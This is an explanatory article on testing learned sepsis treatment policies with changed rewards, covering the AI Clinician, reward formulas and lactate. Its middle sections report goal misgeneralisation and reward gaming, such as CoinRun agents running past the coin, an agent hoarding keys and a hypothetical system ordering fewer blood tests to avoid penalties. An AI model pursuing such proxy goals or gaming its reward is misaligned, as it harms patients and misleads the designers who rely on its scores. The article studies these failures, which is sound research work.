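# Reward re-specification tests for learned medical treatment policies

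## What is a learned treatment policy, and what does its reward do?

A treatment policy is a rule that specifies a treatment for each state a patient may be in. Any doctor who treats by guideline or by habit follows one. To produce a learned treatment policy, a computer program uses the records of thousands of past patients to look for the rule with the highest expected total of a numerical score, called the training reward. In medicine, this reward often represents survival.

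In a reward re-specification test, researchers leave the finished policy unchanged and check whether it still does well under a different reward. The new reward might subtract points whenever a patient's blood lactate rises. The test matters because a policy can earn a high training reward without doing what its designers intended.

Researchers have built many of these policies to decide how much fluid and blood-pressure medicine to give patients with sepsis.

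### Why doctors disagree about doses in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. Each year there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths, according to the international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026). Doctors give antibiotics and, where they can, control the source of the infection. In severe cases, blood pressure falls so far that the organs don't get enough oxygen. Doctors treat this mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure.

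Two measurements appear very often in this work. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score rates organ failure from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse failure. Lactate is a chemical in the blood, measured in mmol/L, that often rises when tissues lack oxygen.

The dispute is about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026), from the medical journal club NephJC, explains that fluid helps up to a point, but after that another dose may do little for the circulation while worsening swelling, fluid on the lungs and heart function. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise giving patients in septic shock at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then taking either a liberal or a restrictive approach if the organs still show signs of poor blood supply.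 The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for both steps.

The best recent evidence favoured neither restricted fluid with early vasopressors nor more fluid with later vasopressors. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) compared the two strategies in the ARISE FLUIDS trial, which randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Over 24 hours, the median patient received 1,140 ml of fluid in the restricted group and 2,248 ml in the other. On the main outcome, the median patient in each group spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the restricted group and 14.4% of the other group had died, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fluid on the lungs was rarer in the restricted group (0.6% against 5.0%), but staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, and the investigators concede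 that biased reporting may explain part of that difference.

So a doctor can reasonably do either, and MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*, a statement from a research institute that took part in the study, recommends fitting the choice to the patient. An average difference of zero is compatible with some patients doing better on fluid and others on vasopressors. A learned policy with enough records might be able to tell them apart, or it might find no such differences. Peake and colleagues looked for differences by age, sex, lactate, severity, infection site and earlier fluid, and found no meaningful ones, although six coarse splits of under a thousand patients are a weak search.

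The dispute also affects the choice of method. Most machine learning needs examples labeled with the right answer, and here nobody knows the right answers. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave this as their reason for preferring reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the outcome.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

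Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Its basic terms carry over to the bedside fairly directly.

The **state** is a summary of the patient at one moment, such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The **action** is the treatment for the next few hours, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. A **transition** is the move from one state to the next, and its probabilities depend on the state and the action. The **reward** is a single number given after each action, and it is high when things go well. A **policy**, written π, assigns each state either an action or a probability for each possible action.

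Rewards arrive at different times, and the **discount factor** γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later ones count for less. The **return** is the discounted total of the rewards over a patient's whole course. Finally, the **value** of a policy is the return that it would earn on average, starting from a given state *s*:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \mid s_0 = s \right)$$

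Here *r* with a subscript is the reward at that time step, *T* is the last step, and 𝔼 means an average over everything that might happen to the patient under policy π. Training a policy means searching for the π that makes this number as large as possible.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from sepsis data. Survival earns +100, death −100, and every earlier step 0. In the data, 21% of patients died, so the average final reward was 79 − 21 = 58. The average patient's record had 13 steps, and with γ = 0.95 the discount over 13 steps is about 0.51. The doctors' treatment therefore had a value of about 30, compared with about 50 if nobody had died.

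Researchers who set a discount factor for technical convenience also unintentionally reward early discharge. With γ at 0.95, a patient who survives after 13 steps is worth 51 points, and one who survives after six steps is worth 74. A policy could thus raise its value by shortening the stays of patients who were going to live anyway.

All of this rests on the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that a designer can always meet the assumption by including more of the history in the state. In practice, the designer has to decide which history matters. For a patient on vasopressors, it might be the last dose, the total dose so far, or the timing of every dose.

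### Learning from records alone

In a video game or a simulated robot, a program learns by trial and error. It sometimes takes random actions, observes the results, and keeps what works. This cannot be done with septic patients, because some of the random actions would kill them. Even a finished policy cannot be tested on patients straight away because, as Gottesman and colleagues note, researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice.

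The program is therefore trained by **offline reinforcement learning**, in which it learns from a fixed set of records and never acts. Each entry holds a state, the action a doctor took, the reward and the next state. The pattern of treatment in those records is the clinicians' policy, which the program does not have to copy. Doctors differ, so patients in similar states got different doses, and if one dose tended to lead to better outcomes, the program can prefer it in every such state. It can also combine the best decisions of many doctors into a course of treatment that no single patient received.

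One problem that arises easily is confounding. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and also die more often, so if the state leaves out how sick they were, the treatment looks harmful.

The other is a lack of data on actions that doctors rarely take. The value of these actions has to be estimated from little evidence, and as Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position*, the estimates tend to be too high. A policy that always picks the highest-valued action will then pick these overvalued ones. Gottesman and colleagues saw this happen. Their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With almost no untreated patients for comparison, the records could not show that withholding treatment would be worse.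 A common precaution is to keep the learned policy close to the clinicians' policy, which limits both the damage and the possible improvement.

Without experiments, researchers also have to estimate a finished policy's value from patients whom doctors treated in some other way. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its estimates are open to serious doubt.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced the design that later researchers adopted as their standard in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained their system, the AI Clinician, on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of anonymised intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American intensive care units.

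They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, with 48 variables at each step. A clustering algorithm sorted these steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Two more states represented death and discharge.

Each action combined a dose of fluid with a dose of vasopressor for a four-hour period. Each drug had five dose levels: none, and four bands that each covered a quarter of the non-zero doses doctors actually gave. This made 25 possible actions. The model left out antibiotics, ventilation and all other treatments.

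The reward came only at the end: +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. With a discount factor of 0.99, survival was worth only slightly more after a shorter stay (94 points after six steps, 88 after 13).

Komorowski and colleagues first counted how often each action led from each state to each other state, and turned the counts into transition probabilities. They excluded any transition that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy could recommend only what doctors did fairly often. They then used policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, computes its value in every state, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. They repeated the whole process 500 times with different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence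 bound.

When preparing the data, the team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment as futile, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The records reflect several medical aims, so they had to remove some patients before a reward with a single aim would fit the data.

The main claim about the AI Clinician in 2018 was that the value of its treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. On the test hospitals, the median estimated values were 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Its policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave. Patients in those hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses happened to match the policy's recommendations.

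All of these results came from old records, and no patient in the study was treated on the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective trials. The ARISE FLUIDS trial later tested a change in the same general direction, with less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and found no benefit. Its result doesn't support the idea that doctors as a group were making a large, harmful mistake by giving too much fluid and starting vasopressors too late, though it did not test the AI Clinician, whose advice varied from patient to patient.

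Researchers have continued to use the AI Clinician's set-up even though its claim has not held up. Raghu and colleagues had already used the same four-hour steps and grid of doses in 2017, but with a neural network instead of the 750 clusters and a reward based on SOFA and lactate as well as survival. Luo and colleagues used the AI Clinician's task in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments, but changed the outcome from death within 90 days to death in hospital to tie it more closely to the treatment.

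### What designers want, what they reward, and what the policy does

The **intended objective** is what the designers and clinicians want the policy to achieve for patients. In sepsis, that includes more than survival. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guideline stresses that many survivors live with new or worse physical, cognitive and mental problems. The ARISE investigators measured days alive and out of hospital because they wanted to count more than deaths.

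The **training reward** is the number that stands in for all this. Under the AI Clinician's reward, a patient who goes home after a week and a patient who spends most of the 90 days in hospital both earn +100 at the end. In ARISE FLUIDS they would have scored very differently. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward with only two outcomes leaves no room for secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost. Adding more terms is hard because clinically meaningful outcomes are "sparse, delayed, and difficult to explicitly specify", according to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

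A more detailed reward can also backfire. Riachi and colleagues imagine a system that chooses blood tests as well as treatments and loses points for bad test results. It could avoid losing points by ordering fewer tests, and the patient's infection would get worse without being detected.

**What the policy does** depends on more than its reward. The policies that gave the sickest patients minimal treatment were rewarded simply for survival, which is a sensible goal. The fault lay in the missing data. In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only care it could give. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

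Their most awkward result came from changing only the random starting point used to cluster patients. They sorted patients into 100 clusters and trained a sepsis policy, then repeated the process four times with the same data, algorithm and options. The new policies agreed with the original on about 26% of treatment choices.

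## What is goal misgeneralisation, and does changing the reward test for it?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when training produces a policy that serves the wrong goal, even though the reward is sensible and the records are good. This can happen when two goals require the same treatment for almost every patient in the records. The mistake stays hidden until the policy is applied to patients for whom the two goals require different treatments.

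Changing the reward is not enough by itself to test for goal misgeneralisation, because it mostly tests whether the designers chose a bad training reward.

### The definition

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and later researchers build on their definition. An agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns to maximise a reward *R*. Something in the environment then changes. The agent has misgeneralised if it keeps its skills but earns little of *R*, and behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward, *R′*, which they call the behavioural objective.

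They call *R* the intended objective because they assume that the training reward expresses what the designers want. This assumption is reasonable for a game, but in medicine the reward often differs from what the designers want.

The phrase "looks like the pursuit of" describes only behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state that their own version of the definition does not require a system to represent a goal internally or desire to reach it.

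Langosco and colleagues made the idea precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. One explanation is that τ came from an agent seeking some reward. The other is that it came from a "device", a rule that reacts to its surroundings without any goal. A policy misgeneralises if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

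$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of τ averaged over all candidate rewards, and the right side is its probability averaged over all candidate devices. They tried this on a small grid where any open square could be the goal. For a simulated walker that kept going to the goal's old location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. For one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so for those the team proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

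*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their version, the agent must be optimal for the training reward under all training conditions. Under new conditions, it must be optimal for some other reward and fall very far short of the best achievable score on the training reward. What counts as "very far" is still a judgement, and in sepsis nobody knows the best achievable survival.

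Friedl and colleagues also prove that if two sufficiently different goals favour exactly the same policies throughout training, a method that does not favour any of those policies over the others may produce one that misgeneralises. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

### CoinRun

The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a computer-generated level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

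Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly got the coin when it was in the way, and its small advantage over the script may come from being better at not getting killed or stuck.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through. But the part of the program that estimates the value of each state gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the policy and the value estimates had learned different wrong goals. Many sepsis policies choose the action with the highest estimated value, so they can't diverge from their value estimates in this way.

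Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and more variation reduced the misses further.

The 2% figure is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran similar experiments with a simulated mouse in a maze. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal there at the expense of the right one, for example because the cheese isn't in its usual corner. Standard training needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of their tasks and about 1% in the third.

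They also proved that a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Training only finds a policy within some tolerance ε of the best one. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and distinguishing levels make up a share α ≤ ε of training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still fall within that tolerance. To address this, they had a second program keep choosing the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, was largest. This did better than standard training in most of their tests, but it requires distinguishing levels to train on, and a hospital can't generate new patients to provide them.

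Another game by Langosco and colleagues is closer to medicine. The agent earned points only by opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the team switched to twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had been a frequent sign of progress towards a rarer reward. Lactate readings relate to survival in a similar way, because they are taken many times during a patient's stay and usually improve before the patient does well.

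Newer systems show such habits too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language-model agent in a maze with a key and a locked door. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced the agent's behaviour.

### Two failures that look similar

A policy may simply **lose its capability** in new conditions. In CoinRun, such an agent dies or gets stuck. A sepsis policy might give senseless doses because a new hospital records lactate in different units. Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, which they would check by seeing whether a little further tuning is enough.

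The other failure is **reward misspecification**, where the training reward fails to express the intended objective. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the policy's unwanted behaviour scores on the training reward. It scores well if the reward is misspecified and badly if the policy has misgeneralised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between a goal that is an imperfect proxy and a system that learns the wrong general lesson from its training data.

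Misspecification is a concern in sepsis. Riachi and colleagues consider plain survival rewards less prone to it than rewards based on SOFA. But a survival reward comes only once per patient, which makes learning slower and value estimates noisier, so many designers add intermediate rewards. In a typical example, *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives 15 points for survival, deducts 15 for death, and also penalises high SOFA scores and rises in SOFA or lactate along the way. In *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, Nanayakkara (2022) criticises such rewards as mostly ad hoc and says researchers typically don't check whether maximising them is a reasonable clinical goal.

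A misspecified reward and goal misgeneralisation can produce the same behaviour. For example, two policies might give identical doses, always choosing whatever will lower lactate, and some patients might die as a result. If the first policy was trained with a lactate reward, it did what its designers asked and the reward was wrong, but if the second was trained with a survival reward, it misgeneralised. Correcting the first requires a better reward, whereas correcting the second requires records of patients for whom lowering lactate and surviving call for different treatment. Rescoring cannot distinguish the two policies, because identical doses earn identical scores under every reward.

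### Why a new reward leaves the behaviour unchanged

The value of a policy depends on the policy π, the reward *R* and the environment *E*, which in medicine means the patients and how they respond to treatment. We can write it as

$$V^{R}(\pi; E)$$

In Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, the policy π and the reward *R* stay fixed while the environment *E* changes. A re-specification test changes *R* instead, keeping π and *E* fixed.

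A learned treatment policy usually chooses doses from the patient's state alone. The reward shaped the policy during training but isn't an input to it. Adding a lactate penalty after training therefore changes the policy's score, but not the doses patients receive or which patients survive.

Feeding the reward to the policy wouldn't necessarily help, because the policy may not learn to use it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order and could see the rewards it had just received. It trained alongside a partner that often showed it the right order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following the new partner even as the agent's score fell further below zero.

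Rescoring can still reveal effects that the training reward ignored, which is useful evidence about misspecification. For example, it might show that a policy keeps patients alive but leaves many with high lactate for days.

Changing the reward can also help detect goal misgeneralisation once the environment has changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the same policy under two rewards, one for reaching the cheese and one for reaching the corner, on maze levels where the cheese was away from the corner. A low score on the first and a high score on the second suggested that the policy had learned the wrong goal. On ordinary levels, where the cheese is in the corner, the same policy would have scored well under both.

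### Four procedures and a lactate example

Researchers can mean at least four different things by testing a policy with a changed reward or under changed conditions.

| Procedure | Policy | Reward | Patients | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Same | New | Same | How good is the existing behaviour by another standard? |
| Retraining | New | New | Same | What behaviour would the other reward have produced? |
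| Adapting | Adjusted | New | Same | How well can the existing policy move to the new aim? |
| Changing the patients | Same | Same | New | Does the policy still serve its training reward when conditions differ? |

Suppose designers train a policy to maximise survival, using records in which patients whose lactate falls nearly always recover. Without anyone realising, the policy has learned to choose whatever dose will normalise lactate.

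A policy that lowers lactate would score very well if rescored with a penalty for rising lactate. The score would reassure the designers, although this habit should worry them. A policy that did serve survival might score worse, if saving some patients meant tolerating high lactate for a while. Many different goals can fit the same behaviour, so neither result identifies the goal.

**Retraining** on the lactate reward would produce a second policy. Tan and colleagues used the same algorithm, network and settings for every sepsis policy and changed only the reward, so that they could attribute differences in behaviour to it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compared a reward for survival with one for correcting an immediate disturbance of the circulation, and the second reward produced policies closer to what doctors did.

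In the lactate example, the old and new policies might give nearly the same doses. That would suggest that the records cannot separate the two goals, but it wouldn't show which goal the old policy serves. Different doses would also be hard to interpret. Gottesman and colleagues' policies changed greatly when only the random starting point changed, so a retraining study needs to show that the new reward changes the policy more than a different random starting point does.

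**Adapting** starts from the finished policy and adjusts it to the new reward, with or without further training. Further training may leave the old goal partly in place. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then a second one, and tested them on pairs of objects they had never encountered together. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, and features of the first goal still attracted them even when the second goal lacked those features. The mazes were very simple, but the result is a reason not to assume that a policy adapted to a new reward has the same goals as one trained on it from scratch.

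The people adapting a policy also have to know which reward they want. Armstrong and colleagues showed their company's algorithm 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards. It produced two candidate goals, roughly "reach the right" and "get the coin". After a human chose "get the coin", further training raised the success rate from 59% to 72%.

**Changing the patients** is the only one of the four that matches the definition of goal misgeneralisation. For example, the lactate policy might be used in a hospital where many patients have high lactate even though their tissues get enough oxygen, with survival still as the reward. The policy has misgeneralised if it still lowers lactate competently while patients die who could have lived.

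The original records might not reveal this. In an invented example, the two goals call for different treatment in 2 of every 100 patients. Half of those patients die if treated to lower lactate, but all would survive with better treatment, so the policy causes one extra death per 100 patients. Under the AI Clinician's scoring, a death scores 200 points lower than a survival before discounting, so the policy's average score falls by 2 points. An estimate from old records could easily miss a difference that small. If 50 of every 100 patients at the new hospital are of this kind, the same policy causes 25 extra deaths per 100.

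*Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018) came close to combining rescoring with a change of patients, in simulation. The researchers trained a policy to treat simulated sepsis with drugs that act on the immune system's signalling molecules. They judged it by mortality rather than by its training return, because they considered the reward only a tool for guiding training. Across 500 different settings of the simulated patient, mortality was 46.0% without treatment and 0.8% under the policy, and no setting did worse with it. This is good evidence against misgeneralisation within that simulator, but it isn't a full re-specification test, because the training reward already favoured healing and the researchers did not introduce a competing clinical aim.

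### Asking an expert for help

Some researchers have tried to limit the damage by having a policy hand control to an expert when it reaches an unfamiliar state. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The expert was another program, trained on levels with moved coins. The ordinary agent handed control to it whenever a measure of the agent's uncertainty crossed a threshold.

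Any amount of help improved the results. But when measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action triggered the requests, it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked better than using these measures, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network had never learned to represent the coin, since in training it could succeed by going right.

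The result extends beyond that game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand over. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and handing over at random again did surprisingly well.

This is discouraging for the lactate policy, because a patient with high lactate from an unusual cause may look like thousands of patients in its records, especially if the state doesn't include the cause. The policy would then choose its usual dose with its usual confidence, and an alarm based on uncertainty wouldn't go off. Before relying on such an alarm, a hospital could at least check that doctors find more bad doses by reviewing the ones it flags than by reviewing the same number chosen at random.

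## Which alternative rewards make clinical sense, and how good a guide is lactate?

An alternative reward is useful in a re-specification test only if clinicians have a reason to care about it. The serious candidates are survival to a set date, scores of how ill the patient is during treatment, and penalties for heavy treatment. Each leaves out something important. Lactate is a common choice in sepsis research, and doctors have tested it in a randomised trial by aiming for normal lactate and counting deaths.

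### Survival, and when to count it

Survival is the least controversial reward, but a designer still has to choose when to measure it. Komorowski and colleagues measured it at 90 days, Luo and colleagues at the end of the hospital stay, and Raghu and colleagues at the end of the intensive care stay.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, defend the earliest date because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. If a patient leaves intensive care in good condition and dies 60 days later, a 90-day reward marks the whole course of treatment as a failure. The policy may then learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake.

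A reward can also measure survival over too short a period. If the reward is for leaving intensive care alive, a patient who dies on the ward the next day counts as a success. Harm from the first three days, such as kidney damage, may also take weeks to kill a patient. Rewarding one-year survival would capture more of this delayed harm, but it would also include more deaths unrelated to the sepsis, and hospitals would have to link their records to a death register.

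Measuring survival at a later date makes more sense for testing a policy than for training one. Unrelated deaths make any estimate less certain, but they can't make the policy worse once training has ended. At any date, survival alone doesn't measure how well the patient recovers.

### Scores of illness along the way

Designers who add a reward at every step usually choose the change in SOFA, but this can penalize a policy for giving vasopressors. In the original version of the score, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point for circulation, and a patient on a small dose of norepinephrine gets 3. Starting that dose therefore worsens the score by 2 points, even if the patient is better off. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, a benchmark of simulated patients, acknowledge that the score depends on the treatment as well as on the patient. Their reward also subtracts a separate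 penalty for vasopressors, so the same dose counts against the policy twice. They had to drop the blood-clotting part of SOFA because too many values were missing, and the liver part barely changes in many patients because laboratories seldom measure bilirubin.

NEWS2, the early warning score that British hospitals use on general wards, has nearly the reverse problem because it ignores vasopressors. It runs from 0 to 20, adding points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and 2 more if the patient needs extra oxygen. Nurses can measure all of this at the bedside, so the data are plentiful. But a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of a large dose of norepinephrine gets no points for blood pressure. A policy that gives vasopressors freely could therefore look bad under SOFA and good under NEWS2 for the same patients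 and doses. NEWS2 also includes no blood tests, so it can miss a failing liver or kidney.

A third option is to predict the patient's risk of death at each step and reward the policy for lowering it. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, did this for sepsis on the advice of their clinical colleagues. They trained a separate model on patients they had set aside to estimate the probability *p* of dying in hospital. They designed their policy to keep the log odds of death, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as low as possible over the next 20 hours.

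A reward based on predicted risk of death combines many measurements into one number that doctors understand. Its weakness is that the risk model learns who dies under doctors' usual treatment. Some measurements predict death without causing it, and a policy that improves one of those will lower the predicted risk without changing the real risk.

Parbhoo and colleagues found it easier to choose a reward for HIV, the other disease they studied. They rewarded a low viral load and a high count of immune cells, and deducted points for mutations in the virus. Doctors already judge HIV treatment by viral load and blood counts. For sepsis, the team found relatively little clinical literature on what to optimise.

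### Penalties for heavy treatment

All the rewards so far concern the patient's condition, but a designer can also subtract points for the treatment itself. Xu and colleagues argue that without this penalty, a policy may mask a patient's decline with intensive treatment, improving the next set of readings while doing long-term damage. With the penalty, if two treatments lead to the same change in the patient, the lighter one scores higher.

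Some patients need heavy treatment, but a treatment penalty would raise the score of policies like the one Gottesman and colleagues reported, which recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Such a penalty makes sense only alongside a measure of outcome, and somebody has to decide how much improvement justifies a given dose.

### The SOFA-and-lactate formula

The best-known attempt to combine several of these signals for sepsis is the reward of Raghu and colleagues. At each four-hour step before the last, the policy receives

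$$r_t = -0.025\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} = \text{SOFA}_t > 0) \; - \; 0.125\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t) \; - \; 2\tanh(\text{lactate}_{t+1} - \text{lactate}_t)$$

The first term subtracts 0.025 if the SOFA score is above zero and hasn't changed. (𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.) The second subtracts 0.125 for each point SOFA rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. The third penalises a rise in lactate and rewards a fall. At the last step the policy receives +15 if the patient survived the intensive care stay and −15 if not.

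The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Raghu and colleagues used it because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change, and they did not want the effect of one extreme reading to come close to the reward for survival. A lactate rise of 0.5 mmol/L subtracts 0.92 points, a rise of 1 subtracts 1.52, and a rise of 5 subtracts just under 2. The cap also means that a fall spread over several steps adds more points than the same fall in one step.

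Under these weights, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward as much as a SOFA rise of 12 points, half the scale. Even a rise of 0.1 mmol/L, the smallest difference that many laboratories report, lowers it by 0.20, which is more than the drop when an organ worsens by one SOFA grade. So between admission and the final outcome, the reward depends mostly on lactate. The team's stated aim was to penalise high SOFA scores, but the first term penalises a patient who stays at 20 no more than one who stays at 1.

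Raghu and colleagues report that they tried several sets of weights and chose these to keep the intermediate rewards small relative to the final one. They give no clinical reason for making lactate count so much more than SOFA. If a policy was trained with this formula, a re-specification test that adds a lactate penalty hardly changes the aim, so a good score would be unsurprising.

Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) still used all three terms of the formula in *medDreamer*, where they trained a sepsis policy partly on simulated patients. Clinicians set the weights, and the outcome was survival at 90 days. In *MEDR*, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat the general recipe, a final reward for survival plus smaller intermediate rewards, as the state of the art among hand-made designs, though like Nanayakkara they consider such rewards largely ad hoc.

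### Three ways to penalise lactate

"A penalty for lactate" can mean at least three things. Raghu and colleagues penalise a rise since the last step. MedGym monitors the level, measured as the share of time that a patient's lactate stays below 4.0 mmol/L. Doctors often look at clearance, which is how quickly lactate falls. For example, the trial protocol *Early goal-directed therapy using a physiological holistic view* set a target for lactate to return to normal or drop by more than 20% every two hours.

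The table applies the three rules to four invented patients over a single step. For simplicity, it counts a patient as failing to clear lactate if the level is still above 2 mmol/L and has fallen by less than 20%.

| Lactate before and after (mmol/L) | Rise since last step (Raghu and colleagues' term) | Level above 4.0 | Failure to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 1.9 | −1.43 | No penalty | No penalty |
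| 9.0 → 9.0 | 0 | Penalty | Penalty |
| 10.0 → 7.0 | +1.99 | Penalty | No penalty |
| 3.0 → 2.7 | +0.58 | No penalty | Penalty |

The rules disagree about every patient. The rule in the first column penalises a healthy person whose lactate moves within the normal range but ignores a patient whose lactate stays dangerously high. The threshold rule penalises a patient who is recovering fast from a very high level. Researchers who report that a policy did well or badly "under a lactate penalty" therefore need to state which rule they used.

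Lactate thresholds also vary widely between the 2026 benchmarks. MedGym uses 4.0 mmol/L for sepsis and 2.0 for patients with acute low blood pressure. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) sets the sepsis limit at 8.5, although many of the same people worked on both papers. Its best policy counted as safe in 100% of simulated runs while lactate averaged 6.23 mmol/L, well above MedGym's limit. The team concedes that 8.5 needs more clinical justification, since doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal and associate levels above 4 with significantly higher mortality.

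For predicting only who will die, the lactate level seems to be the best of the three. *Review of the Predictive Value of Biomarkers in Sepsis Mortality* describes a study of 1,060 patients with septic shock, 265 of whom died within 28 days. At six hours, median lactate was 2.5 mmol/L in survivors and 4.6 mmol/L in those who died, and lactate had cleared by 35.4% and 14.8%, respectively. Both measures were associated with death, but the level predicted it better.

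However, a policy changes treatment to lower lactate rather than only using lactate to predict outcomes, and this helps patients only if the treatments that lower lactate also keep them alive.

### Why lactate can rise when tissues have enough oxygen

A high lactate can mean that tissues are short of oxygen, which is how doctors traditionally interpreted it. Cells break glucose down into pyruvate, which they need oxygen to burn. Without enough oxygen, pyruvate builds up and cells turn it into lactate. Lactate can also rise for other reasons, so restoring the circulation isn't always the right response to a high reading.

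High lactate has many other causes. Bakker and Singer (2026), in *How to use lactate levels to guide septic shock resuscitation*, suggest treating it as an indicator of bodily stress. Under stress the body releases adrenaline, which makes muscle break down glucose faster. According to one account in *Sepsis-associated hyperlactatemia*, cells then produce pyruvate faster than they can burn it, and lactate rises even with plenty of oxygen. The heart, brain and kidneys can also use muscle lactate as fuel, so some of the rise may be helpful.

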